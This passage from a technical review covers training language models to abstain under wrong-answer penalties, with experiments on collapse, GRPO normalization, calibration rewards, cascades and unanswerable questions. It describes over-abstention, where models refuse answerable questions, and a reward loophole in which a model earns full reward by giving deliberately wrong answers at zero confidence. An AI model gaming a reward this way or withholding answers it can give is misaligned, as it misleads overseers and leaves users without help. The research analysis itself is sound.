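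The proof for whole responses assumes that separate parameters control the content of answers and the content of refusals. An ordinary Transformer uses the same parameters for both, so the proofs don't cover it, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments did use ordinary Transformers, which suggests that the mechanism also operates in models the proofs don't cover. But both models came from the same family and answered short factual questions, and refusals written after a stretch of reasoning remain untested.

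### Does mean accuracy predict collapse?

The first condition is easy to check against other experiments. The table lists runs by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Bottman and Oblomkov in which the penalty was beyond break-even, ordered by the ratio of success rate to threshold. The success rates come from λ = 0 models, except in grade-school mathematics, where they come from the starting model.

| Problems | Success rate | Break-even λ | λ used | Ratio to threshold | Abstention after training |
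|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 88% | 7.7 | 10 | 0.97 | 34% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 70% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Logic puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | 10 | 0.92 | About 10% of easy, over 95% of hard |
| Logic puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | 20 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 70% | 2.3 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 99% or more |
| MedMCQA | 50% | 1.0 | 2 | 0.75 | 79% |
| MedMCQA | 50% | 1.0 | 5 | 0.60 | 93% |
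| MedMCQA | 50% | 1.0 | 10 | 0.55 | 99.6% |

Every run that collapsed was beyond break-even, as the theory requires. Being beyond break-even puts a run at risk of collapse but doesn't guarantee it. Five of the eight runs beyond break-even kept answering some problems, although the medical model at λ = 5 came close to collapse.

The three runs with ratios of 0.92 or more all avoided collapse. Runs on the logic task could still recover at roughly that ratio, but eight runs on four kinds of problem are too few to set a safe limit. The limit may also depend on which success rate is used to calculate the ratio. Before training, the puzzle model ran out of tokens so often that answering every puzzle would have lost at least 0.17 points on average even at λ = 1. Based on that initial success rate, all the penalized puzzle runs had penalties above break-even, but only the one at λ = 20 collapsed.

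The runs that survived were more accurate on the problems they still answered than their mean success rates suggest. For example, the medical model at λ = 2 passed the threshold test although its mean success rate was far below the threshold. The remaining answers in such a run earn points on average, so training tends to reinforce them. Mean accuracy indicates the initial direction of the shared push, but the accuracy of the remaining answers better predicts whether the model will keep giving them.

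Jha and colleagues' medical models also fit this pattern. Their highest penalty, λ = 1.86, was above the break-even penalty for Granite (0.9), which collapsed, and below it for Qwen (2.1), which didn't.

The KL penalty made no obvious difference. The puzzle runs had no KL penalty, so a weakening of its effect can't explain the collapse at λ = 20. The grade-school runs had a small one (β = 0.001), and it didn't prevent the collapse at λ = 9.4.

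### Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty

When answers are rare, standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the chosen penalty.

Take a group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer that earns a reward of $R$. The group's mean is $R/8$ and its standard deviation is $|R|\sqrt7/8$, so the answer's advantage is

$$\frac{R-R/8}{|R|\sqrt7/8} = \pm\sqrt7 \approx \pm2.65.$$

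The size of $R$ cancels, leaving only its sign. A correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 100. Training then favours answering whenever the success rate is above 50%, which is the threshold for λ = 1. Without the division, the advantages at λ = 10 would be +0.875 and −8.75, in the intended ratio of one to ten.

If the model solves a problem 70% of the time, answering it at λ = 10 loses 2.3 points on average, yet groups with a single answer push the model towards answering. The penalty also cancels in any group that mixes abstentions with answers that are all correct or all wrong. It matters when abstentions are mixed with both correct and wrong answers. With one correct answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions at λ = 10, the correct answer gets +0.63 and the wrong one −2.63.

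Che and colleagues calculate that these opposing effects balance when the model answers roughly one time in $G$, where $G$ is the group size. For problems with success rates between 50% and the threshold, group size, not λ, would therefore determine how often the model answers. They confirmed the cancellation by training a four-parameter decision rule on frozen outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When answers were rare, changing λ did not change the direction or size of the average update.

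TruthRL's main runs aren't affected, because they used λ = 1. The version in which abstaining earned 0.5, equivalent to λ = 3, also used standard GRPO, so its real threshold may have been lower than 0.75. Mohamadi and colleagues left out the division when training on the puzzles, so it can't explain the collapse there.

### TIAR strengthens the push and keeps the threshold

Pan and colleagues tested an abstention reward of $1-2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct. This reward weakened the signal for correct answers on hard questions. Their main method, TIAR, avoids this problem by computing the standard GRPO advantages from rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and then adding $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention.

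For example, if a group has one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, $\hat p$ is 0.2, and TIAR raises the advantage of each abstention from the standard +0.54 to +1.14. If the group has four correct answers, one wrong one and the same three abstentions, TIAR lowers the advantage of each abstention from −0.54 to −1.14.

TIAR has the same threshold as TruthRL's fixed reward, 0.5 whatever the difficulty of the questions, although Pan and colleagues contrast the two. The term they add is positive when $\hat p$ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so it only strengthens the existing incentive to abstain below the threshold and to answer above it. Random variation in $\hat p$ doesn't change this, because its average over groups with at least one answer equals the true success rate. For a wrong-answer penalty of $\lambda$, the matching term would be $\lambda-(1+\lambda)\hat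 p$, which changes sign at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

TIAR can't revive a model that has stopped answering either, because it adds nothing to a group without answers.

The measured benefit is small. After 20 training steps, TIAR had a better abstention score than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the fixed reward. Adding the term at 0.3 times its full weight made both abstention and accuracy much worse than omitting it or adding it in full, which is hard to explain except by chance variation between runs. Each result comes from a single run, so the better scores on 17 test sets could also be due to chance. The test sets also consist largely of unanswerable questions, so they provide little information about a model's threshold on problems it can sometimes solve.

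### Warning signs and remedies

Most of these signs appear in the training samples before the model stops answering altogether.

| Sign in the logs | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward rises towards 0 while the model answers fewer easy problems | Abstentions are replacing correct answers as well as errors | Judge the run by its coverage of easy problems and by whether its score exceeds 0 |
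| Answers become rarer and their accuracy stays below the threshold | The model is losing the race | Return to a checkpoint that still answers often, and lower λ below its break-even value |
| Abstention rises as fast on easy problems as on hard ones | Updates on hard problems are spilling over | Lower λ or train on a larger share of easier problems |
| Nearly every group consists only of abstentions | Training has almost no signal left | Stop and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
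| At a high λ, the model keeps answering some problems it solves only 50–80% of the time | Division by the standard deviation may be cancelling the penalty | Turn the division off |
| Many attempts earn a penalty on problems the starting model can solve | The checker or the token limit is failing good attempts | Audit the rejected answers, train the answer format first, or raise the limit |
| Abstentions disappear from the samples | The model is heading towards answering everything | Raise λ, and check that the prompt invites abstention |

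Comparing the accuracy of the remaining answers with the threshold requires a fair number of answers. If a batch has only 20 answers and 17 are correct, the true accuracy could easily be above or below a 91% threshold, so it helps to pool answers from several training steps.

Before training, one can calculate what share of the problems must be easy for answering everything to break even. Suppose the model solves easy problems 95% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. The break-even share is then 40% at λ = 1 and 82% at λ = 4.5. Removing all the hard problems, however, would remove most of the incentive to abstain.

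Sampling more responses does little for a collapsed model. If the model answers 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions. Some training systems discard such groups and sample again until the batch is full. This gives each update more signal but requires many more samples, and Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the expected progress per sample from the reward.

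Strengthening the usual KL penalty is also a poor remedy, because its pull toward the starting model fades in the same way. The reverse form, which measures the divergence from the starting model to the trained one, would keep its pull because the penalty grows without limit as answers disappear. In the theory of Che and colleagues, it keeps the answer rate roughly proportional to β. At β = 0.01 the rate would be around 1%, which would leave some answers in each batch but is far too low for a useful model.

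If a model has stopped abstaining, and a higher penalty and a clearer prompt don't bring any abstentions back, a short supervised stage with examples of "I don't know" can. This stage has to be light, or the model may abstain indiscriminately, as Jha and colleagues' MATH model did.

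## Changing the threshold after training

A model trained with one error penalty has one fixed threshold for abstaining. If errors later become more serious, or if users disagree about how serious they are, its developer has to train another model. Alternatively, the developer can train a model to answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be correct. Each user can then choose a penalty λ and discard answers whose stated confidence is below λ/(1+λ). Other approaches vary the penalty in the prompt during training, pass problems the model abstains on to a second model, or use an external process to stop the reasoning when it is going badly.

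### Why the true probability is the best report

Suppose a model gives an answer that is correct with probability $p$ and reports a confidence of $q$. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$R = y - (y-q)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for a correct answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the report. A correct answer therefore earns $2q-q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the average reward is

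$$p(2q-q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when $q=p$ and negative otherwise. Honest reporting earns $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same weakness even with a reward of 1 for correctness. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, reported with 20% confidence, would earn −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The wrong answer would earn more whenever the model's chance of success was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness prevents this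 for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, but the logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded.

If the model could report only 0 or 1 as its confidence, the Brier reward would be the same as the penalized reward at λ = 1, with zero confidence in place of "I don't know". A correct answer with full confidence would earn 1, a wrong answer with full confidence would earn −1, and any answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

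Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, extend the connection to every threshold. They put all thresholds $t$ on one scale by giving 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining. A model that reports $q$ answers at every threshold below $q$ and abstains at the rest, so its average reward over all thresholds is

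$$\int_0^q (2y-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2yq - q^2,$$

which is the Brier reward again. Training on it amounts to training for all thresholds at once, with equal weight. Half of that weight falls on penalties below 1 and only 9% on penalties above 10.

### Three experiments with trained confidence

The table compares three methods with models that had no confidence training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It matters more for abstention because a threshold is useless without that separation.

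| Method and test | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 72.9% → 72.7% |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | 0.56 → 0.18 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 36.1% → 39.5% |

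Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the analysis. When they told an ordinary RLVR model to write the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model without the analysis achieved 0.09. On mathematics, though, RLCR's confidence separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.67) than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers (0.78). A short supervised stage before RLCR closed that gap but lowered accuracy on other subjects.

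*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with the logarithmic score by training only the confidence report. Llama-3-8B first answers a factual question. Training then treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, so the model can't earn more reward by giving a worse answer. The gain in calibration varied between models, and Qwen2.5-7B still had a calibration error of 0.13 after training. The scale is also too coarse for high penalties. The two highest reports stand for probabilities of 0.9 and 1.0, so every penalty above 9 gives the same policy, which is to accept only answers rated 10.

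Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Besides the Brier reward, they tried using the critic to estimate confidence. The critic is a second network that the PPO training algorithm already trains to predict the reward, so this method needs no extra training. Its prediction at the last token had a calibration error of only 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.88. The method isn't available with GRPO, which has no critic.

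Their best-known result is a score of 0.806 for one version of their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5, which they only prompted for its confidence. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of right to wrong answers improves over answering everything, averaged over all thresholds. The small model's ratio rose by a factor of 2.2 and GPT-5's by 1.2, so the small model was better at recognizing its errors. But GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the small model 38.5%, so GPT-5 still ended with the better ratio, about 2.6 against 1.4.

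They also had the model rate each step of its written solution, although training used only the final answer. One version multiplied the step ratings to get the confidence in the answer, and another used the lowest rating. Ten steps rated 80% multiply to 11%, so the first version can give a solution low confidence even when no step has a low rating. Using the lowest rating worked better for flagging individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74.

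### When the two approaches should agree

In the ideal case, a threshold on confidence and training under a penalty lead to the same decisions. Mohamadi and colleagues state the first three of these premises, and the conclusion also needs the fourth:

1. Both models have the same candidate answer to each problem, with the same chance $p$ of being correct.
2. The confidence model reports $q=p$.
3. The user discards answers with a confidence below λ/(1+λ).
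4. The penalty-trained model has learned the decision rule that earns the highest reward.

The second and third premises mean the confidence model's answers reach the user exactly when $p$ is above the threshold. The fourth means the other model answers in the same cases. The first means the answers are equally good, so the two models have the same expected score.

Any of these premises can fail except the third, which is up to the user. The first fails if a penalty changes what a model learns to solve. A model that abstains on hard problems stops practising them, while a confidence model keeps attempting everything. But a penalty might also teach a model to check its work more carefully. The second premise fails to some extent in every experiment above, and the fourth fails badly when a run collapses. The argument is therefore not enough to predict which approach will do better with real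 models.

### The matched comparison on mathematics

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with an RLCR reward on the same MATH problems as their penalty-trained models, then applied the threshold for each penalty. The table gives the confidence model's results at each threshold, then the scores of both approaches per hundred problems. Rounding causes small mismatches in the last column.

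| λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Confidence model's score | Score of the model trained at that λ | Advantage of penalty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 88.7 | 88.5 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 79.9 | 81.4 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 69.3 | 73.7 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 51.9 | 55.7 | +4.0 |
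| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 16.7 | 35.4 | +18.6 |

Part of the gap arises because the confidence model was underconfident just below the 0.91 threshold. Its results at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 are almost identical, so it gave very few answers a confidence between those values. But raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 removed 41 answers per hundred problems. About 92% of those answers were correct, so they were worth giving even at λ = 10.

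A user could correct for this by choosing the cutoff that scores best on held-out problems. At λ = 10, a cutoff of 0.83 would have raised the confidence model's score by about 6 points and cut the gap from 18.6 to about 12. At λ = 2, a cutoff of 0.50 would have cut the gap from 4.4 to about 1. (Choosing freely among the penalty-trained models would also help their side, by up to 1.4 points.)

The Brier reward may explain why high thresholds are difficult. If a model reports 85% for an answer that is right 95% of the time, it loses only 0.01 in training. At λ = 10, the user then discards an answer worth 0.45 on average. Training with a penalty of 10 gives the model a much stronger incentive to get such decisions right.

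The comparison is also uneven because it sets five training runs, each with a checkpoint chosen for its own penalty, against one confidence run. The researchers trained each model only once, so gaps of one or two points could easily be noise, but a gap of 12 or more probably isn't.

### The case for training confidence

Che and colleagues recommend having the model report its confidence along with an answer to every question. Every answer gets a grade, so training can't stall as it does when a model collapses into always abstaining. The expected gradient on the reported confidence is proportional to $p-q$, which is zero only when that confidence equals the model's actual chance of being correct.

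They tested this on the same mixture of easy and hard factual questions that had made their penalty-trained models abstain on nearly everything, again with a threshold of 0.82. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

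They also argue that the reward for correctness should have more weight than RLCR gives it. With equal weights, a correct answer earns only $2q$ more than a wrong one. If a model reports 5% confidence on a hard problem, solving it earns only 0.1 more than failing, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward, so training only weakly reinforces the model's rare successes. Che and colleagues doubled the weight on correctness in their experiments, which raises the difference to 1.1.

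However, they estimated each model's confidence with a simple linear readout of its internal state, taken after the question and before any answer, instead of having the model write its confidence in words. With this readout, the smaller model also abstained on many questions that it could answer correctly more than 90% of the time. The experiments therefore support the claim that confidence training avoids collapse, but they provide little evidence about the quality of a confidence score that a reasoning model writes after a long solution.

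The two groups also worked in different conditions. On MATH, a model that answered everything would lose only slightly even at a penalty of 10, and none of the penalized runs collapsed. Che and colleagues chose a mixture on which answering everything lost heavily. Penalty training may be better when the model already solves most problems, and confidence training when it doesn't.

MedMCQA would be a good dataset for testing this, since the model trained at λ = 5 gained almost nothing there and the one trained at λ = 10 abstained on nearly everything. A fair test would give both approaches the same total compute, train each with several seeds, and try RLCR with both weights on correctness. The confidence model's cutoff should be chosen on one set of problems and the model scored on another. The test should also make the penalty-trained models answer every problem. If their forced answers are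 no better than the confidence model's, any advantage they still have must come from better decisions about when to answer.

### Training one model on many penalties

A developer could instead state the penalty in the prompt and vary it during training, so that one model learns to respond to different penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH, drawing λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Abstention rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest stated penalties, compared with a range of 34 points for separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the model trained on all five.

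The choice of 3.6 explains much of the result. If a model ignores the number in the prompt, its average reward over the five penalties is

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\lambda}\big[P(\text{correct})-\lambda P(\text{wrong})\big] = P(\text{correct}) - 3.6\,P(\text{wrong}),$$

because 3.6 is the average of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Training such a model on varied penalties is therefore equivalent to training it at λ = 3.6. To do better, it has to discover that the number matters.

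Learning to adjust to the penalty's value adds little reward. Using the separately trained model that matches each of the five penalties gives an average score of 66.9 per hundred problems, while using the λ = 1 model for all five gives 65.1. A model that adjusted to the penalty as well as the separate models do would therefore gain less than two points over one that ignored its value, and the varying penalties make that gain hard to detect during training.

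Wu and colleagues had less success with a similar method. They drew a threshold $t$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$. In preliminary runs of 60 steps, Qwen3-4B's abstention hardly depended on the stated threshold. The model also abstained too often at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

They attribute this to noisy training, but the average penalty may also have contributed. The penalty $t/(1-t)$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, and its average over all thresholds is infinite, so a model that ignored the threshold in its prompt would do best by never answering. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have limited this effect if they used it. The rewards in their derivation of the Brier score range from −1 to 1 and would remove the problem, but they did not report training a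 prompted model with these rewards.

### Passing abstained problems to another model

Someone who has already trained several models can combine them. Mohamadi and colleagues give each problem first to the λ = 10 model. If it abstains, they pass the problem to the λ = 5 model, then to those trained at 2, 1 and 0, until one answers. The user can adjust the trade-off by ending the chain earlier. The table gives their MATH results, with scores per hundred problems at two penalties.

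| Penalties in the chain | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.85% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 1.00 | 60.1 | 49.1 |
| 10, 5 | 82.62% | 5.37% | 12.01% | 1.34 | 77.3 | 55.8 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.69% | 6.23% | 7.08% | 1.46 | 80.5 | 55.5 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.54% | 6.86% | 4.60% | 1.53 | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 89.97% | 9.96% | 0.07% | 1.58 | 80.0 | 40.2 |

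The full chain uses fewer queries than sampling the λ = 0 model several times and taking the most common answer, but it is slightly less accurate. The chain gets almost 90% of problems right with 1.58 queries on average. Voting over 16 samples gets 91.05% right with about ten times as many queries. Voting over four samples gets 90.20% right and 9.73% wrong, both slightly better than the chain's rates.

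Adding the last model gives 1.4 more correct answers and 3.1 more wrong ones per hundred problems, so it raises the score only when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is below about 0.46.

When errors are penalized, the chain also has little advantage over querying only the model trained with the matching penalty. At λ = 1 its best score is 81.7, compared with 81.4 for the λ = 1 model alone. At λ = 5 the scores are 55.8 and 55.7. The chain helps more when errors carry no penalty, scoring 1.5 points more than the λ = 0 model alone. On the logic puzzles, the corresponding gain was about four points, from 84% to 88.1% correct, with 2.2 queries per puzzle.

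### Asking the same model again

A model's second attempt at a problem may go better than its first, so an abstention needn't be final. Mohamadi and colleagues reran the λ = 1 model on each puzzle it had abstained on until it answered, up to 64 attempts in total. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%.

The model abstained at first on 19 of every 100 puzzles but answered them later, and it got about 15 of those 19 (79%) right. If abstention depended only on the puzzle, the model would have abstained on these every time. So on the puzzles, "I don't know" mostly means that this attempt failed. Harder puzzles may still produce more failed attempts, which would explain why abstention rises with difficulty.

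This changes what counts as over-abstention. A model may be right to withhold its current answer even if it could solve the puzzle on another try. The tests of calibrated abstention count abstentions from single attempts, so they measure the decision to withhold an answer but not the decision whether to try again.

The results differ on MATH, where the λ = 1 model went from 87.6% to 90.3% correct with up to 16 attempts, using 1.43 queries per problem on average. It had abstained on only 6.1% of first attempts, so each of those problems took about seven more attempts on average. Fewer than half of those problems ended in a correct answer. Abstention on MATH therefore seems to depend more on the problem and less on the attempt.

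Asking again after an abstention also lowers the effective threshold, because the process accepts the first answer the model gives. Suppose a model abstains in 90% of its attempts at a problem, answers wrongly in 8% and correctly in 2%. Repeating the question until the model answers raises the chance of a wrong answer from 8% to 80%. On the puzzles, the additional answers were right 79% of the time, so they raise the score only for penalties below about 3.8. At λ = 5, the score per hundred puzzles would fall from 62.5 to 57.5.

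### Stopping in the middle of the reasoning

The methods so far wait for the model to finish an attempt. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate at every token how likely the current attempt is to end in a correct answer. When the estimate drops below a threshold $r$, the system stops generating and abstains. The threshold is also the reward for abstaining, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A user can change $r$ without retraining anything.

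A small network with about ten thousand parameters computes the estimate from the language model's internal state. To train this network, the researchers collected complete solutions and labelled every position by whether the solution's final answer was correct. This training does not change the language model.

They tested the method on Olympiad problems with two small models, setting $r$ so that each abstained on 90% of the problems. Phi-3, which solves 16% of the problems when it answers everything, got 64% of its remaining answers right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tried. Qwen2.5, which solves 43% when it answers everything, got 91% right, compared with 75% for the best alternative. At λ = 1, Phi-3 would score about +3 per hundred problems with this method and −3 with the alternatives. Deciding from the question alone saves more tokens than stopping midway, because the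 model never starts a solution. Stopping midway kept 63–86% of that saving when the models abstained on 10% of problems, and 92–95% when they abstained on 90%.

If the estimates are accurate, the rule never does worse on average than answering everything or deciding from the question alone, but it can still stop too early. Suppose an attempt has a 40% chance of success, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.5, and a short check would reveal whether the attempt has worked. Stopping immediately earns 0.5, while running the check and abstaining only if the attempt has failed earns an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Davidov and colleagues account for this in their theory, which guarantees that the rule matches a decision at a fixed later point only if attempts that look bad don't recover before then. Reasoning models often recover by noticing a contradiction and starting again, so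 a user who cares more about correct answers than about saving tokens may do better to let a doubtful attempt continue.

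## Whether the behaviour carries over to new subjects and unanswerable questions

Most of the models so far were tested on the same kind of problems they were trained on. In use, a model will also be given questions that look different, and some that have no answer.

### A new question format in the same subject

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on MedMCQA, then tested them on another medical exam, MedQA. Questions in both exams have four options, and no question appears in both. MedMCQA mostly tests recall, and its questions have a median length of 11 words. MedQA questions describe a patient's case and have a median length of 114 words. Scores in the table are points per hundred questions, using the penalty for wrong answers shown in each row.

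| λ | Threshold | Coverage | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Score | Score of the λ = 0 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 75.6% | 32.8% | 56.6% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 26.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% | 4.8 | −42.5 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 5.6% | 0.8% | 85.7% | 0.8 | −185.0 |

Every penalized model in the table passes the threshold test, with conditional accuracy one to three points below its MedMCQA figure. The result at λ = 2 is the most convincing, because a model that answered every question would get only 52.5% right and clearly fail. At λ = 5 the model answers only about 70 of the 1,273 questions, too few to distinguish its 85.7% accuracy from the 83.3% threshold. The scoring rule in the prompt probably didn't cause the abstention by itself, since the 11 released models almost never abstained on MedQA when the prompt stated a penalty.

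The models also abstained on the right questions more often than they would by chance. The λ = 0 model solved 36% of the questions that the λ = 1 model mostly skipped, and about 57% of the rest. It solved 45% of the questions that the λ = 2 model mostly skipped, and about 77% of the rest.

This comparison is weak evidence on whether abstention rises with difficulty. MedQA has no difficulty labels here, and it wasn't harder than MedMCQA for the λ = 0 model, which got 52.5% of MedQA and 50.1% of MedMCQA right. The comparison is evidence against the rival explanation that the models had learned to skip long questions. MedQA's questions are ten times as long as MedMCQA's, yet the λ = 1 model abstained on only 24% of them, compared with 46% of MedMCQA's.

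That drop is hard to explain, because the λ = 0 model's average success rates on the two exams are so similar. MedQA may contain fewer questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, or a detailed case may make the model more confident than it should be. The λ = 1 model gained 5 points over the λ = 0 model on MedQA and about 10 on MedMCQA, so some of its selectivity may not have transferred. These results cover transfer between two multiple-choice exams in one subject, and nobody has reported how the puzzle models do on medicine or the medical models on mathematics.

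### Search agents

A search agent is a language model that looks things up, often several times, before it answers, so its chance of being right depends partly on what it finds. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts. They used questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and MuSiQue for reinforcement learning, and also tested the agent on HotpotQA, which they left out of that training.

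In one set of runs, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and abstaining earned a fixed amount, which is also the threshold for answering. The table compares the unfamiliar collection with the harder of the two familiar ones.

| Threshold | HotpotQA, abstained | HotpotQA, conditional accuracy | MuSiQue, abstained | MuSiQue, conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 67.6% | 0.3% | 39.3% |
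| 20% | 12.1% | 74.7% | 19.5% | 42.1% |
| 40% | 20.3% | 78.7% | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| 60% | 28.3% | 81.7% | 48.3% | 58.8% |
| 80% | 30.8% | 83.5% | 50.7% | 57.0% |

On HotpotQA the agents pass at every threshold, including 80%, where an agent that answered everything would fail. On MuSiQue they narrowly miss the 60% threshold and fall far short of 80%, although they had trained on that collection. Question difficulty mattered more here than whether the agents had trained on the collection.

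These agents had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. Without that stage, a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led agents to abstain on 99.9% of questions. A likely cause is division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a reward's size. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) saw something similar in their own search agents, which abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps when trained with the division and a penalty of just 0.1.

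Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. If an earlier version of the agent solved the question with probability $p$, the reward for abstaining is $1-p^{\gamma}$, so a smaller γ encourages answering. A further term adjusts this reward when the agent abstains more or less often than expected. Ignoring this adjustment, at their preferred setting of γ = 0.2, answering has the higher expected reward once $p$ exceeds about 0.25. This threshold corresponds to λ of about 0.3. On HotpotQA, AWA-RL produced 21.9% wrong answers and 68.4% correct ones, compared with 32.3% and 67.4% for the same training without a reward for abstaining.

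Across the three collections, though, this agent's abstention didn't follow difficulty. It abstained on 34% of 2Wiki questions, but only 14% of MuSiQue and 10% of HotpotQA. MuSiQue was the hardest collection for the agent trained without the abstention reward, which got 39% of it right, compared with 59% of 2Wiki and 67% of HotpotQA. The abstaining agent seems to have recognized its failures much better on 2Wiki, where its conditional accuracy was 77%, than on MuSiQue, where it was 46%. Agents trained without the imitation stage did abstain most on MuSiQue, so the examples in that stage may be responsible for the mismatch.

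### When no answer is correct

A question without a correct answer has no success rate. A checker could mark every definite answer as wrong, which would set $p$ to 0 and make abstaining the better choice at any positive penalty. But all unanswerable questions would then count as equally hard, even though they differ in how easy the flaw is to notice, which is a separate property from how hard a problem is to solve.

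A model trained to abstain on hard problems may not recognize unanswerable ones. Hard problems tend to produce long working, contradictions and dead ends. A word problem with a missing number may produce none of these if the model fills the gap with a plausible number, because the remaining arithmetic may be easy. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues give an example of a model that calculates the saving on an appliance by assuming a $9.99 handling charge that is not in the problem.

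Five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were tested on 1,000 mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key condition. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The best model abstained on 52% of the problems and the worst on 18%. Depending on the model, it made up the missing information and gave an answer in 17–29% of cases, and was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit in another 31–54%.

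The models often seemed to have detected that a problem was unanswerable. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer, the models replied "I don't know" at least once in 53–85% of the cases that had run out of tokens, and in 19–47% of those that had ended in an invented answer. Long responses gave them many chances to do so, which inflates these figures. A simple classifier provides better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, it could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy in most of the models, using only their internal activity. A system that monitored this activity and intervened raised abstention in one 7-billion-parameter model from 21% to 74%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 70% to 67%.

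Training on hard problems with a penalty for wrong answers could plausibly help when the model runs out of tokens, since it teaches the model to stop when its reasoning isn't making progress. It seems less likely to help when the model invents a detail early and then has no difficulty reaching an answer.

### What ordinary reasoning training does

AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable questions from Kirichenko and colleagues, is the broadest test of this kind. They tested 20 models, most of them from 2024. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on questions whose answers nobody knows to almost zero on medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. On grade-school mathematics problems with the context removed, models that were better at solving the original problems were also better at abstaining. On questions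 whose answers had changed since training, the relation was reversed.

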